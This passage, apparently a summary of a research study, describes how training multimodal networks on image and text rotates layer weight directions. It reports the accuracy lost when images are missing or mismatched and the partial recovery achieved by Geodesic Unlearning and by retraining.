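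The researchers examined individual layers to see what training on both streams had changed. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which amplifies some directions in the input more than others. For each multimodal network, they measured the average angle between the most strongly amplified directions and the corresponding directions in the text-only network.

Larger angles went with larger losses, with a correlation of 0.91 across the 27 combinations after adjusting for differences between network families. In the cross-attention network on SNLI-VE, the angle was about 16 degrees in a layer where the streams interact and only about 2 degrees in the final classifier. The correlation doesn't prove that the rotation causes the loss, so the researchers also tried reversing the rotation.

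Geodesic Unlearning rotates the main directions in one layer partway back towards those of the text-only network. This raised the cross-attention network's score without images from 66.35 to 74.41, recovering about half of the avoidable loss, and barely changed its score with both streams. It had almost no effect on BLIP-2, where the researchers think the dependence may be spread over more layers.

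Retraining on both complete inputs and inputs without images worked better. It raised the cross-attention network's score without images to 79.92, though its score with both streams fell by 0.94. BLIP-2 improved from 70.64 to 75.05. Neither network reached its text-only score, so training recovered much of the avoidable loss, but there was no evidence that it replaced information only the image could provide.

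The study didn't test adversarial attacks, but one experiment used misleading images. On A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, a network with both image and text streams scored 50.8 per cent. Its accuracy fell to 38.9 per cent without images and to 39.9 per cent with images shuffled between questions. A text-only network scored 47.2 per cent, so using the text alone would have been more accurate than combining it with the wrong image.
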